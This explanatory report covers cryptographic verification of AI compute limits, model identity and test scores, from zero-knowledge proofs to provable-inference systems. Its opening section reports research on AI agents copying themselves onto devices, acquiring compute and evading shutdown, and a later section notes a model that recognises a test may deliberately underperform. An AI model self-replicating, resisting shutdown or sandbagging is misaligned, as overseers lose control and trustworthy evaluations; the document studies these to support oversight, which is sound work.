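# Privacy-preserving cryptography for enforcing rules on AI compute and AI agents

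## What are the rules, and what would have to be proved?

Privacy-preserving verification is a set of techniques from cryptography and computer security that let one party check a claim about data it never sees. In AI governance, these claims are about compute and AI agents. Compute means the chips that train and run AI models and the arithmetic those chips do. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks, such as buying things or writing software, with little supervision. The prover is the party that must show it kept a rule, and the verifier is the party that checks. A prover could be an AI company, a cloud provider, a government or a person whose agent is shopping online, and a verifier could be a regulator, a rival government or the shop.

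Four tools appear often in the proposals. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Remote attestation gives a distant verifier a hardware-signed statement of what software a machine has loaded. Confidential computing runs programs inside a protected part of a processor, so that the machine's operator cannot look inside. A selective-disclosure credential is a signed digital document that lets its holder prove one fact and hide the rest. Engineers developed all four for other purposes, such as cloud security and digital identity, and most uses of these tools for AI rules are still proposals.

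### Why self-replicating AI leads to licences and registries

An AI model consists of a large file of numbers, called its weights, and software to run it. Anything that can copy the file to another machine and run it there can create a second copy of the model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for an agent becoming able to copy itself, obtain compute and evade shutdown, so that a population of copies keeps running without permission. In an open network, no one has the authority to switch them all off. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues had models copy themselves between deliberately vulnerable test machines, and note that containing such an agent means disabling every copy.

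Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, estimate that small models may be months away from spreading across cheap household devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes. In their simplified tests, the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process. Models with 30 billion parameters (individual weights) or fewer managed many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. The researchers had made the hacking step easy, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. The copies would also be slow. Fifteen TV boxes at about $55 each ran a 26-billion-parameter model at less than half a token (a word or part of one) per second, and a past botnet of two million infected devices had about the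 computing power of 40 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. AI systems have already broken into outside computers and out of their own test environments, but full escape remains hypothetical, according to Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*.

A copy that needs more computing power than TV boxes provide has to get chips elsewhere, and a cloud provider will rent them to almost anyone with a payment card. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute summarises the institute's older tests, in which models did consistently well at obtaining compute, for example at finding their way around a provider's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep their access. Rental is therefore an obvious point for a check. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government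 have compute providers verify their customers' identities, as banks must. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests tying such checks to licences, so that only approved users could get enough compute to train an advanced model.

Other proposals apply rules to chips or agents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 hardware mechanisms and describes plans for registries of AI chips, licences without which a chip would stop working, and on-chip meters that count operations. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which agents of a given class and their copies must be registered. A legally responsible person could be liable for any copy that an agent makes without registering it, and registered agents could have a duty to report unregistered agents they encounter.

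Not all of these rules come from fear of runaway copies. The Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious customers to the US Department of Commerce, and its sponsors want to stop China from renting chips it is not allowed to buy (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Another bill is more closely connected to AI acting on its own. Members of the US House of Representatives responded to a hacking incident involving an OpenAI model by proposing to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

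The rules already in force are milder. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Developers supply the compute figure themselves, and Ansari found that none of the EU, the UK and the US had an independent technical way to check reported figures or detect unreported training runs.

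A threshold like this is also far beyond the TV boxes. An H100 does roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, so 40 of them would need about 20 years to reach 10^25. But a self-replicating model doesn't need to reach the threshold, because it only has to run weights that somebody else has already trained.

### What inspection would expose

The simplest way to enforce any of these rules is to let an inspector look. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a system in which cloud providers would log all access and usage patterns under each user's identity, and regulators would inspect the identity records, usage logs and system configurations. Only the largest users would need a licence, but providers would have to count everyone's usage to identify them. Because a customer can split a job among several providers, as Ansari points out, the providers would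 also have to compare their records. Ansari describes a milder proposal by Egan and Heim, under which providers add up each customer's chip-hours without opening the customer's data or code.

An inspector cannot tell from chip-hours alone whether a model passed a safety test or what data went into it, and needs the material itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the policy research institute RAND, lists what a developer would have to declare: model weights, training code, training data and usage data. Weights and algorithms are an AI company's core property, and a rival who copies the weights has the product. If the developer is working for a government, the same files may be state secrets. Usage data are what people typed into the system and what it answered, which can include medical questions, unpublished work and anything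 else users assumed was private.

Baker and colleagues limit the damage by considering only "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. One of their reasons is that checking smaller uses could mean intruding on consumer hardware. That limit is sensible, but the fear of self-replication is a reason to check smaller uses too, because the devices in Zhou and Freeman's study are consumer hardware. To find self-replicated copies by inspection, a government would have to look inside home networks. If registered agents had to report unregistered ones, any registered agent might also report on its surroundings.

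In *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, South (2025) describes how privacy can conflict with auditability, the ability to trace what a system did and hold someone to account. He proposes achieving both through verifiability, the ability to confirm a claim by technical means without blindly trusting whoever makes it. This works only if the claim is precise enough for a machine to check.

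### Turning rules into statements

"Do not build dangerous AI" is not such a claim. "The model with this fingerprint scored below 20% on this test" is. For the rules that come up most often, the statements might look like this:

| Rule | Statement to prove | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | The training run that produced this model used fewer than 10^25 operations | Weights, training data, code |
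| Chip licence | This message comes from a registered chip with a valid licence | The chip's exact location and its workload |
| Safety test | This model, and no substitute, passed the required test | Weights, and perhaps the test questions |
| Accountable agent | A registered person or company answers for this agent | Who that is, until a court or regulator has grounds to ask |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss three things one government might want to check about another: where its AI chips are, whether any known data centre is carrying out an oversized training run, and whether a test result belongs to the model in question. Baker and colleagues translate a longer list of rules into claims that could be checked. For instance, a halt on developing a risky model becomes a claim that no new model has both higher performance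 and a suspect training history. A promise to share a model with other countries becomes a claim that the answers those countries receive come from the promised model.

The compute limit shows how little a verifier may need to know. A common rule of thumb puts the operations in a training run at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about

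6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations,

which is under the EU's line. In principle the prover could show that the result is below 10^25 and keep both the size of the model and the amount of data to itself.

Translating policy goals into technical rules loses something, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody yet knows how to write rules that reliably capture what policymakers care about, so a model can stay under a compute limit or score low on a test and still be dangerous. Cryptography can show only that the prover followed a rule, so it cannot make up for a badly chosen one.

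### Declared and undeclared compute

A perfect proof about one training run doesn't rule out another run. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the job into two tasks, checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules and ruling out undeclared uses. Compute is declared if its owner has reported it for checking, preferably by a method that keeps the contents confidential, and undeclared if the owner has hidden it.

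A declaration can be false, as when a company reports training one model but trained another. It can also be true and still describe a violation, as when a developer lists a model that never had its required test. So the verifier has to confirm that the reported work happened as described, and that the models, data and code involved have the properties the rule requires.

Hidden work can take place on chips the verifier knows about or on chips it does not. For known chips, the remedy is compute accounting, which means showing that the reported workloads add up to everything the chips could have done. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s, which provide 900,000 chip-days over a 90-day quarter. If the verified workloads account for 850,000 of them, 50,000 are missing. At 400 trillion operations a second, those could have performed about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of the EU's threshold. That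 is too little for a single run above the threshold, but the missing chip-days from six such quarters in a row would be enough. Because small violations can combine into a large one, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limits for each check with a margin.

Unknown chips are harder to check, because a cryptographic proof about declared machines contains no information about undeclared ones. The verifier must find out whether there are secret data centres, or large numbers of chips scattered over many sites. This gap can weaken the whole arrangement, because a prover who wants to cheat will pick the route with the smallest chance of discovery. If three of the checks would each catch a violation 95% of the time and the fourth would catch it 10% of the time, the verifier should expect to catch a careful cheat about 10% of the time.

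### Hashes, commitments, Merkle trees and signatures

Most proofs about declared compute use the same few building blocks. One is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, or 64 characters, whether the input is one word or a model's entire weights. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint of the file. Finding two by trying inputs at random would take about 2^128 attempts, a number with 39 digits.

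A *commitment* is a short value, published in advance, that fixes data without revealing them, like a sealed envelope. If Alice and Bob want to toss a coin over the telephone, Alice can write down "heads" and publish a hash before Bob calls the toss. If she hashes only the word "heads", Bob can hash both possible words and see which one matches, so she adds a long random number before hashing and keeps it secret. Bob then learns nothing from the published value (the commitment is *hiding*), and Alice cannot later find another word and number that fit it (the commitment is *binding*). Similarly, a developer can publish a commitment to a model's weights in March and prove things in June about exactly those weights.

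If the data consist of many pieces, a *Merkle tree* lets the owner open one piece and keep the others closed. For example, an owner with eight training documents hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, which gives four hashes, then two, then a single hash called the root. The owner publishes only the root. To show that document 3 belongs to the set, the owner hands over document 3, the hash of document 4, the combined hash of documents 1 and 2, and the combined hash of documents 5 to 8. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the published one. The proof needs three extra hashes for eight documents and only 30 for a billion, which is less than a kilobyte of data. If a document is short or easy to guess, the owner hashes it together with a random number, as Alice did.

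A *digital signature* shows who issued a message and that nobody has changed it since. The signer uses a private key to sign, and everyone else uses a public key to check. In a toy version of the RSA system, the public key is the pair (3, 33) and the private key is 7. To sign the number 4, the signer computes 4^7 = 16,384 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check the signature by computing 16^3 = 4,096, whose remainder after dividing by 33 is 4, the original message. With numbers this small, an outsider could work out the private key in a minute, but real RSA keys usually have more than 600 digits. A valid signature is evidence of who signed a message, but the message can still be false. Much therefore depends on the *root of trust*, which is the key, component or organisation whose honesty every later check relies on.

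### Zero-knowledge proofs

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. The standard illustration uses a colour-blind friend and two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. The prover wants to convince the friend that the balls differ in colour without telling him which is which. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again. The prover says whether the friend swapped them. They repeat this 20 times.

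A proof system needs three properties:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. If the balls really differ, the prover sees every swap and answers correctly each time.
- **Soundness:** a cheating prover with a false statement almost never does. If both balls were red, the prover would have to guess, and 20 correct guesses in a row happen about once in a million tries (2^20 = 1,048,576).
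- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The friend already knew when he had swapped, so he could have written out the whole list of correct answers by himself. A record that he could have produced alone cannot have taught him which ball is red.

For a model, the statement has the form "I know weights that match this commitment, and they pass this test". The commitment, the test and the result are public, and the weights stay secret. Modern systems replace the friend's random choices with the output of a hash function, so the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later without talking to the prover. South uses such proofs, known as zkSNARKs, for claims about a model's performance and fairness. The drawback is that producing a proof takes far more computing than the work it describes.

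The verifier does not have to trust the prover or its hardware, but it does have to trust that the mathematics is as hard to break as cryptographers believe, that the software has no serious bugs, and in some systems that whoever generated the starting parameters destroyed a secret used in making them. It also needs separate evidence that the committed model is the one in use, because a developer could commit to a harmless model, prove favorable results about it, and serve customers a different one.

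### Trusted hardware and credentials

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Confidential computing means running workloads inside TEEs. Baker and colleagues describe how a developer and a verifier who distrust each other could use a TEE to test a model. Both examine the test program beforehand. The developer supplies the encrypted weights and the verifier supplies the encrypted test questions, which only the agreed program on the agreed hardware can decrypt. The program releases a small result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail", with a digital signature confirming which program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

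Remote attestation supplies evidence about the program, but the verifier has to trust the key that signs the statement, the company that put the key into the chip and the component that measures what the machine has loaded. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a chip that proves its location with a private key. If someone extracts the key, the chip can appear to be anywhere. Confidential computing also requires both sides to believe that the isolation holds against an owner with physical access to the machine and plenty of time. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions.

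Credentials prove facts about people and agents. A driving licence shown at a bar proves that the customer is old enough, but it also reveals a name, an exact date of birth and often an address. With a selective-disclosure credential, the issuer hashes each fact with its own random number and signs the list of hashes. The holder reveals only the entry "over 18" and its random number, and the bar checks them against the signed list. If the holder shows the same signed list in two bars, the bars can compare records and recognise the customer. Preventing this requires *unlinkability*, which means that two uses of one credential cannot be tied to the same holder. Some systems achieve it by having the holder prove in zero knowledge that a valid signature exists, instead of showing the signature. An agent could carry such a credential to show that a registered person is responsible for it, without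 naming that person to every website it visits. The verifier has to trust that the issuer checked the facts before signing, and has to accept some risk that the holder has lent or sold the credential.

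## Can a zero-knowledge proof show which model answered?

A provider that has committed to one model can still serve its customers another. Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that smaller models are cheaper to run, which gives the provider a motive. According to *NANOZK*, a paper on proofs for language models, a provider could also round the weights more coarsely than advertised or send back a stored answer. The customer would see fluent text either way. Similarly, outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

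Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. Provable inference attaches a proof that the answer came from weights matching a published commitment. It works on large models today, but producing the proof takes dozens of times as much computing as producing the answer.

### The procedure

A language model consists of dozens of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. Proving an answer takes four steps:

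1. The provider commits to the weights, once per model, and publishes the commitment.
2. It runs the model on the customer's prompt in exact integer arithmetic.
3. It proves that each layer turned its input into its output correctly.
4. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply, without seeing the weights.

The second step is necessary because AI chips normally use floating-point numbers and round after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that a chip may split up the same sum differently depending on how many requests it is handling, and that if this changes one token, every token after it changes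 too. A proof needs a calculation with only one right answer, so the provider replaces the model with an integer version that fixes every rounding rule.

The proof uses remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers short but could let a prover cheat. If the prime were 7, then 12 and 5 would count as the same number, and a prover could pass off 5 as the product of 3 and 4. Sable, a proof system from MoonMath.ai, uses the prime 2,130,706,433 and prevents this by keeping every quantity in the calculation too small to wrap around.

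### Freivalds' test

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. One matrix holds a layer's input and the other holds that layer's weights. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check such a product much faster than anyone can compute it.

Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C, where

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[2, 0], [1, 3]] and C = [[4, 6], [10, 12]].

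The verifier picks a random list of numbers, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it. On one side, B × r = (2, 7), and then A × (2, 7) = (16, 34). On the other side, C × r = (4 + 12, 10 + 24) = (16, 34), which matches. If the prover had changed the 10 in C to 11, the second side would have been (16, 35), and the verifier would have caught the change.

The test saves no work for matrices this small. But Qwen2.5-32B, the model Solberg mainly tested, works with lists of 5,120 numbers. Multiplying two 5,120-by-5,120 matrices the ordinary way takes about 134 billion multiplications. Freivalds' test takes about 79 million, because the verifier only multiplies a matrix by a single list each time.

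The prover must not know r before fixing C. A prover who knew that r was (1, 2) could change the bottom row of C from (10, 12) to (12, 11) without being caught, because 12 + 22 is also 34. If the verifier waits until the prover has fixed C, then picks each number in r at random from two billion possibilities, a wrong product has at most a one in two billion chance of passing.

The test has one great defect for this purpose, which is that the verifier needs to have B, and B contains the weights.

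### The sumcheck protocol

Sumcheck, a protocol from the early 1990s, lets the verifier check the computation without the weights. It reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single value at a random point, which the prover can open from its commitment.

The 10 in the bottom left corner of C is a short sum, 3 × 2 + 4 × 1. It combines the row (3, 4) of A with the column (2, 1) of B. To apply sumcheck, the prover draws a straight line through each pair. The line a(k) = 3 + k gives 3 when k is 0 and 4 when k is 1. The line b(k) = 2 − k gives 2 and 1. Their product is

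g(k) = (3 + k)(2 − k) = 6 − k − k²,

and the claim becomes g(0) + g(1) = 10. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The prover sends the formula 6 − k − k². The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 6 and 4, and confirms that they add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and computes g(5) = 6 − 5 − 25 = −24.
3. The prover shows that a(5) = 8 and b(5) = −3. Their product is −24, so the verifier accepts.

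A prover who claims that the entry is 11 has to send a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, such as 6 − k². At 5 this gives −19, which doesn't match 8 × −3 = −24. The false claim would have passed only if the verifier had picked 0, the only point where the false formula agrees with the true one. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two points, so with billions of points to choose from, the verifier will almost certainly catch a false claim.

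Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a million terms take 20 rounds, and in each round the prover sends only a short formula. To check a whole matrix, the verifier first combines the matrix's entries using random multipliers, much as in Freivalds' test. In a finished system, the random numbers come from a hash of everything the prover has sent so far.

The verifier still has to check that a(5) and b(5) are right. b(5) depends on the weights, so the prover opens it from the commitment. Sable uses an error-correcting code to stretch the weights into lists twice as long. Any change to the weights, even to a single one, changes more than half the entries in the lists. The prover puts the lists in Merkle trees, and each proof opens 153 randomly chosen entries in every list.

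The value a(5) depends on the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, so it becomes the claim that the prover has to justify for the previous layer. The proof works backwards in this way from the reply to the prompt, which the verifier already knows. *NANOZK* instead produces a separate proof for each layer.

### Lookups

Some steps in a model are not sums of products. For example, the model converts scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which is awkward to express in whole numbers. Proof systems replace such functions with a public table of all allowed inputs and outputs. The prover must then show that every input-output pair it used appears in the table.

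Sable does this with a method called LogUp. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3 and the model used 2, 2 and 3. The prover commits to how often it used each entry, which is 0, 2 and 1 times. The verifier picks a random number Z, and the two sides of this equation have to match:

1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3).

With Z = 5, both sides are 7/6. If the prover had used a 4, which is not in the table, instead of the 3, the left side would be 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 = 5/3. The prover could make the two sides equal again by claiming it used the 2 five times, but it had to commit to its counts before learning Z. To handle pairs, the prover uses another random multiplier to combine each input and its output into one number.

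A cheating prover could exploit remainders here too. If it repeats a wrong value a number of times equal to the prime, that value's contributions add up to zero and the check misses it. A text of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups in Qwen2.5-32B, hundreds of times the prime, so Sable checks them in groups of at most about a billion lookups.

### Hiding the weights

None of this is zero-knowledge yet, because the formula 6 − k − k² reveals information about the row and the column, and each opened value reveals information about the weights. A single proof reveals little, but Solberg calculates that anyone who collected about 19,000 Sable proofs could recover every weight by solving equations.

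The remedy is masking, which means mixing in random numbers. Before the sumcheck starts, the prover commits to a random formula, say s(k) = 4 + 3k + 2k², and states that s(0) + s(1) = 13. The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 2. The prover then sends g + 2s, which is 14 + 5k + 3k², instead of g. Its values at 0 and 1 are 14 and 22, and their sum, 36, equals the claimed sum of g plus twice the sum of s, or 10 + 2 × 13. The verifier has confirmed the sum of g without seeing g, because the random coefficients of s hide those of g. The random multiplier stops the prover from misstating the sum of s to make up for a false claim about g.

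The prover must also hide the opened values, so it mixes random numbers into the weights before committing to them. This hides the values for only a limited number of openings. Anthropic's FlashProve system can prove at most 688,127 batches under one commitment, according to Solberg. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests.

Masking need not add much work for the prover. VEIL, a tool built by the company Succinct, adds zero knowledge to proof systems of Sable's general type, and Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, puts the extra work at about 3%. Most of the computation in provable inference goes into proving that the calculation was right.

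### From zkLLM to FlashProve and Sable

In 2024, zkLLM combined sumchecks and lookups to prove the answers of models with up to 13 billion parameters in less than 15 minutes per inference. Qu and colleagues' zkGPT later produced a proof for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. Proofs for larger models remained impractical. The only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model, took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

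FlashProve proves the same model at about 110 tokens a second, more than 5,000 times as fast. Anthropic published it in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and Solberg published Sable the same month. Both systems run on a single graphics processor and rely on hash functions, so they need no secret starting parameters. Most of the FlashProve figures below come from Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec. The Sable figures come from Solberg, who also describes FlashProve's accuracy and what it checks.

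| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main test model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters, all in use |
| Hardware | One Nvidia H100 | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second, in batches of 24 requests | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 a second |
| Proving overhead | About 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
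| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to verify | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| How often the top choice of token differs from the 16-bit model's | 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text | 13.7% of positions |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What a proof checks | By default, one token per window of up to 1,024 | Every token of the reply, the sampling and the stopping point |

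The two overheads aren't directly comparable because they have different baselines. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a popular program for serving models quickly, running on eight H100s. Solberg compared Sable with MoonMath's own program for running the integer version of the model. If that program is slower than vLLM, Sable's overhead would be higher when measured against vLLM.

Maverick, the 400-billion-parameter model in FlashProve, is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many parts. The prover's work therefore depends on the 17 billion parameters in use rather than all 400 billion. A model that used all 400 billion for every token would have needed more than 20 times as much work. Per parameter in use, FlashProve takes about as long as Sable does on Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg found that Sable takes 6 to 11 times as long as FlashProve on a mixture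 of experts.

The cost is modest in absolute terms. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request at public prices for graphics processors, or about $16 per million tokens. The delay may bother users more, since FlashProve takes almost four minutes to prove a batch of 24 full-length requests and about a minute to prove a single one. A customer would read the reply first and receive the proof later.

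Long texts are harder to prove because attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the earlier ones, takes work that grows with the square of the length. Sable took 253 seconds to prove 16,384 tokens split into four separate texts and 398 seconds to prove them as one. An AI agent that works on software for hours can read and write more than 16,384 tokens, and FlashProve's limit is 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words. Even so, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

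Converting the model's numbers to small integers causes the loss of accuracy. A change in the model's top choice of word is often harmless, as when it prefers "big" to "large". Solberg also tested integer versions of two newer Qwen models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They scored within 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points of the originals. The FlashProve report includes no such test.

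But even harmless differences matter to a verifier. If a provider served the original model but tried to prove its replies using the integer version, and the two disagreed on 13.7% of tokens, a 20-token reply would match completely only about 5% of the time. The provider therefore has to either serve the integer version to everyone whose reply it might have to prove or persuade the verifier to tolerate small mismatches.

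### What the two proofs leave unchecked

FlashProve's default setting is weaker than a customer might expect. It checks only that one token is the committed model's top choice to follow the text in the window. The other tokens in the window are just input, so a cheaper model could write them and the committed model could then predict one more token and produce a valid proof. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than being the model's top choice. This account comes from Solberg, who is describing a competing system, but anyone can check it against the code, which Anthropic has released.

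FlashProve also does not check sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the provider usually draws one at random. Suppose a model gives "yes" a 60% chance and "no" 40%. A provider who wants the answer "no" can keep drawing until it comes up, and the answer will still have come from the right model. Sable prevents this by deriving the draw from a random number that the customer supplies. The provider could still refuse to answer until a customer's number gives a draw it likes, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals. If the provider cuts a reply short, the reply still passes FlashProve as complete. Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should have.

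Many providers place hidden instructions ahead of the customer's prompt. These instructions can change the model's behavior, so Sable's verifier has to see them and rejects a proof that hides them. A provider that considers its instructions a trade secret would not want to reveal them.

The customer also needs to get the commitment from a reliable source. With an open model, anyone can download the weights and recompute the commitment. With a closed model, a provider could publish the commitment for its cheap model under the name of its expensive one, and every proof would still be valid. The commitment ensures that the provider keeps using the same weights, but someone else has to establish which model those weights belong to.

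Finally, the software has to match the mathematics. Anthropic's team, which used its model Claude to build much of the system, wrote machine-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The team also built a slow reference verifier that accepts only statements covered by the soundness proof. A faster verifier for daily use agreed with it on every test. Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Nobody has formally checked the prover, either. A bug in the prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false answer, but it could leak the weights, because the prover does the masking.

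### Spot checks

A proof costs 70 to 95 times as much as the answer it covers, so few providers would prove every answer. They could prove a random sample instead. Proving 1% of answers would add 70 to 95% to the cost of serving the model. Proving 0.1% would add 7 to 9.5%, which is closer to what a company might pay for an audit.

A small sample is enough to catch routine cheating. Suppose a provider answers a million requests a day and the verifier checks 1,000 of them at random. If the provider uses a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, the chance that the verifier misses all of them is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the provider swaps the model for only one reply in 10,000, the same check catches it about 10% of the time on a given day. Any single reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked, so spot checks offer little protection against an intruder who needs to alter only one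 important answer.

The verifier must choose which replies to check after they have been sent, or the provider could use the right model only for those replies. FlashProve suits this because it proves requests afterwards in batches. A missing proof must count as a failure, but with some allowance for honest provers, because Sable's integer model is undefined for some inputs and even an honest prover can't complete a proof for them.

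Privacy depends on who does the checking. Customers who check their own replies reveal nothing new. A regulator who checks a sample of everyone's replies would need to see the prompts and replies, because they are part of what Sable proves. A proof could also hide the prompts and replies, for example by showing only that a committed prompt led to a committed reply, but the regulator would then need another way to confirm that the commitments came from real customers.

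### Proving a test score

A developer can use the same method to prove how well a secret model did on a test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed this because the public otherwise has to take developers' results at face value. The system proves that a model produced particular outputs on a set of test data, and packages the proofs into an attestation that others can check.

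Suppose a rule requires a model to score below 20% on a test of dangerous knowledge. The developer commits to the model's weights before the evaluator publishes the questions. The developer then runs the model on each question and proves that the committed weights produced each answer and that the marking followed the published key. It can reveal the final score without revealing the individual answers. Customers can later confirm that the tested model produced their replies by checking that the commitment in the test result matches the one in the proofs attached to those replies.

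The overhead hardly matters here, because the developer incurs it only once. For a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single token, even FlashProve's default check is enough. A thousand questions of up to 1,024 tokens each would make 42 batches and take one H100 about 2.6 hours. But many safety tests now have an agent use tools on a long task, such as breaking into a computer network. These runs are often too long for either system, and part of each run happens in other software, which the proof would also have to cover.

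Such a proof can hide the questions from the public but not from the developer, who has to run the model on them. An evaluator who wants to reuse secret questions needs a different arrangement, such as the protected hardware that Baker and colleagues describe. A model that recognises a test may also deliberately do badly on it, and the proof would then certify a real score that understates what the model can do.

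### What an authentic answer is worth

A proof of origin is evidence of which weights produced a text, but not that the text is true or the model is safe. If a committed model explains how to make a nerve agent, the proof for that reply is as valid as the proof for a harmless one. If someone trained a hidden flaw into the weights before the provider committed to them, the commitment covers the flaw too.

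The proof is more useful when someone has examined the weights. Constantin reports that regulators could, for example, keep a list of models that have passed their tests and check that providers serve only those. A company could also prove to a third party that it used a particular model. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, gives Anthropic's example of a developer who wants to show that a strong cybersecurity model has checked their software. According to the same article, neither Anthropic nor any other lab has plans to deploy FlashProve.

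Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. For instance, a regulator might want to check that a data centre is answering customers and not training a new model. Proofs of its replies would account for some of the centre's chip time, but would not show what the chips did the rest of the time. Proving facts about training is a separate problem that requires more computation.

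A proof also does not identify who ran the model or where. Anyone with the weights of an open model can produce valid proofs for it on suitable hardware. A self-replicating copy of the model could do the same, and if it runs on a hacked TV box, customers are unlikely to ask it for a proof.

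## Can a training run be shown to have kept to a limit?

A model's finished weights are poor evidence of how much compute its training used, since two weight files of the same size can come from runs that differ tenfold in length. To check a developer's compute figure against a limit, a regulator needs evidence about the run itself, which may have lasted months on thousands of chips.

No developer can yet show that a frontier model's training run kept to a limit. In the most detailed proposal, the developer publishes hashes during training and later proves a random sample of the steps. This could show that a declared run was no larger than reported. To rule out a second run on the same chips, the verifier would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time.

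### The cost of proving every step

Training repeats one procedure, called a step, perhaps 100,000 times. In each step the model reads a batch of text and predicts every next token, and the software measures how far off the predictions were, which is called the *loss*. The software then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the loss. This is called *backpropagation*. Finally, it adjusts all the weights slightly. A proof of training has to cover the predictions, the backpropagation and the adjustments for every step, whereas a proof of inference covers only the predictions.

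*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Baker and colleagues that puts the proving overhead at about 500,000 times the original computation. At that rate, proving a $100 million training run would cost about $50 trillion. The newest inference proofs have an overhead of only 41 to 95 times, but even at 50 times, proving the run would cost $5 billion.

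Rounding is another obstacle, because Freivalds' test and sumcheck would reject the rounded results of a correctly working chip. Inference provers therefore run an integer version of the model. A developer would have to do the actual training in integers, since a proof about an integer copy of the run would not cover the original. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model whose main training run was done entirely in integers.

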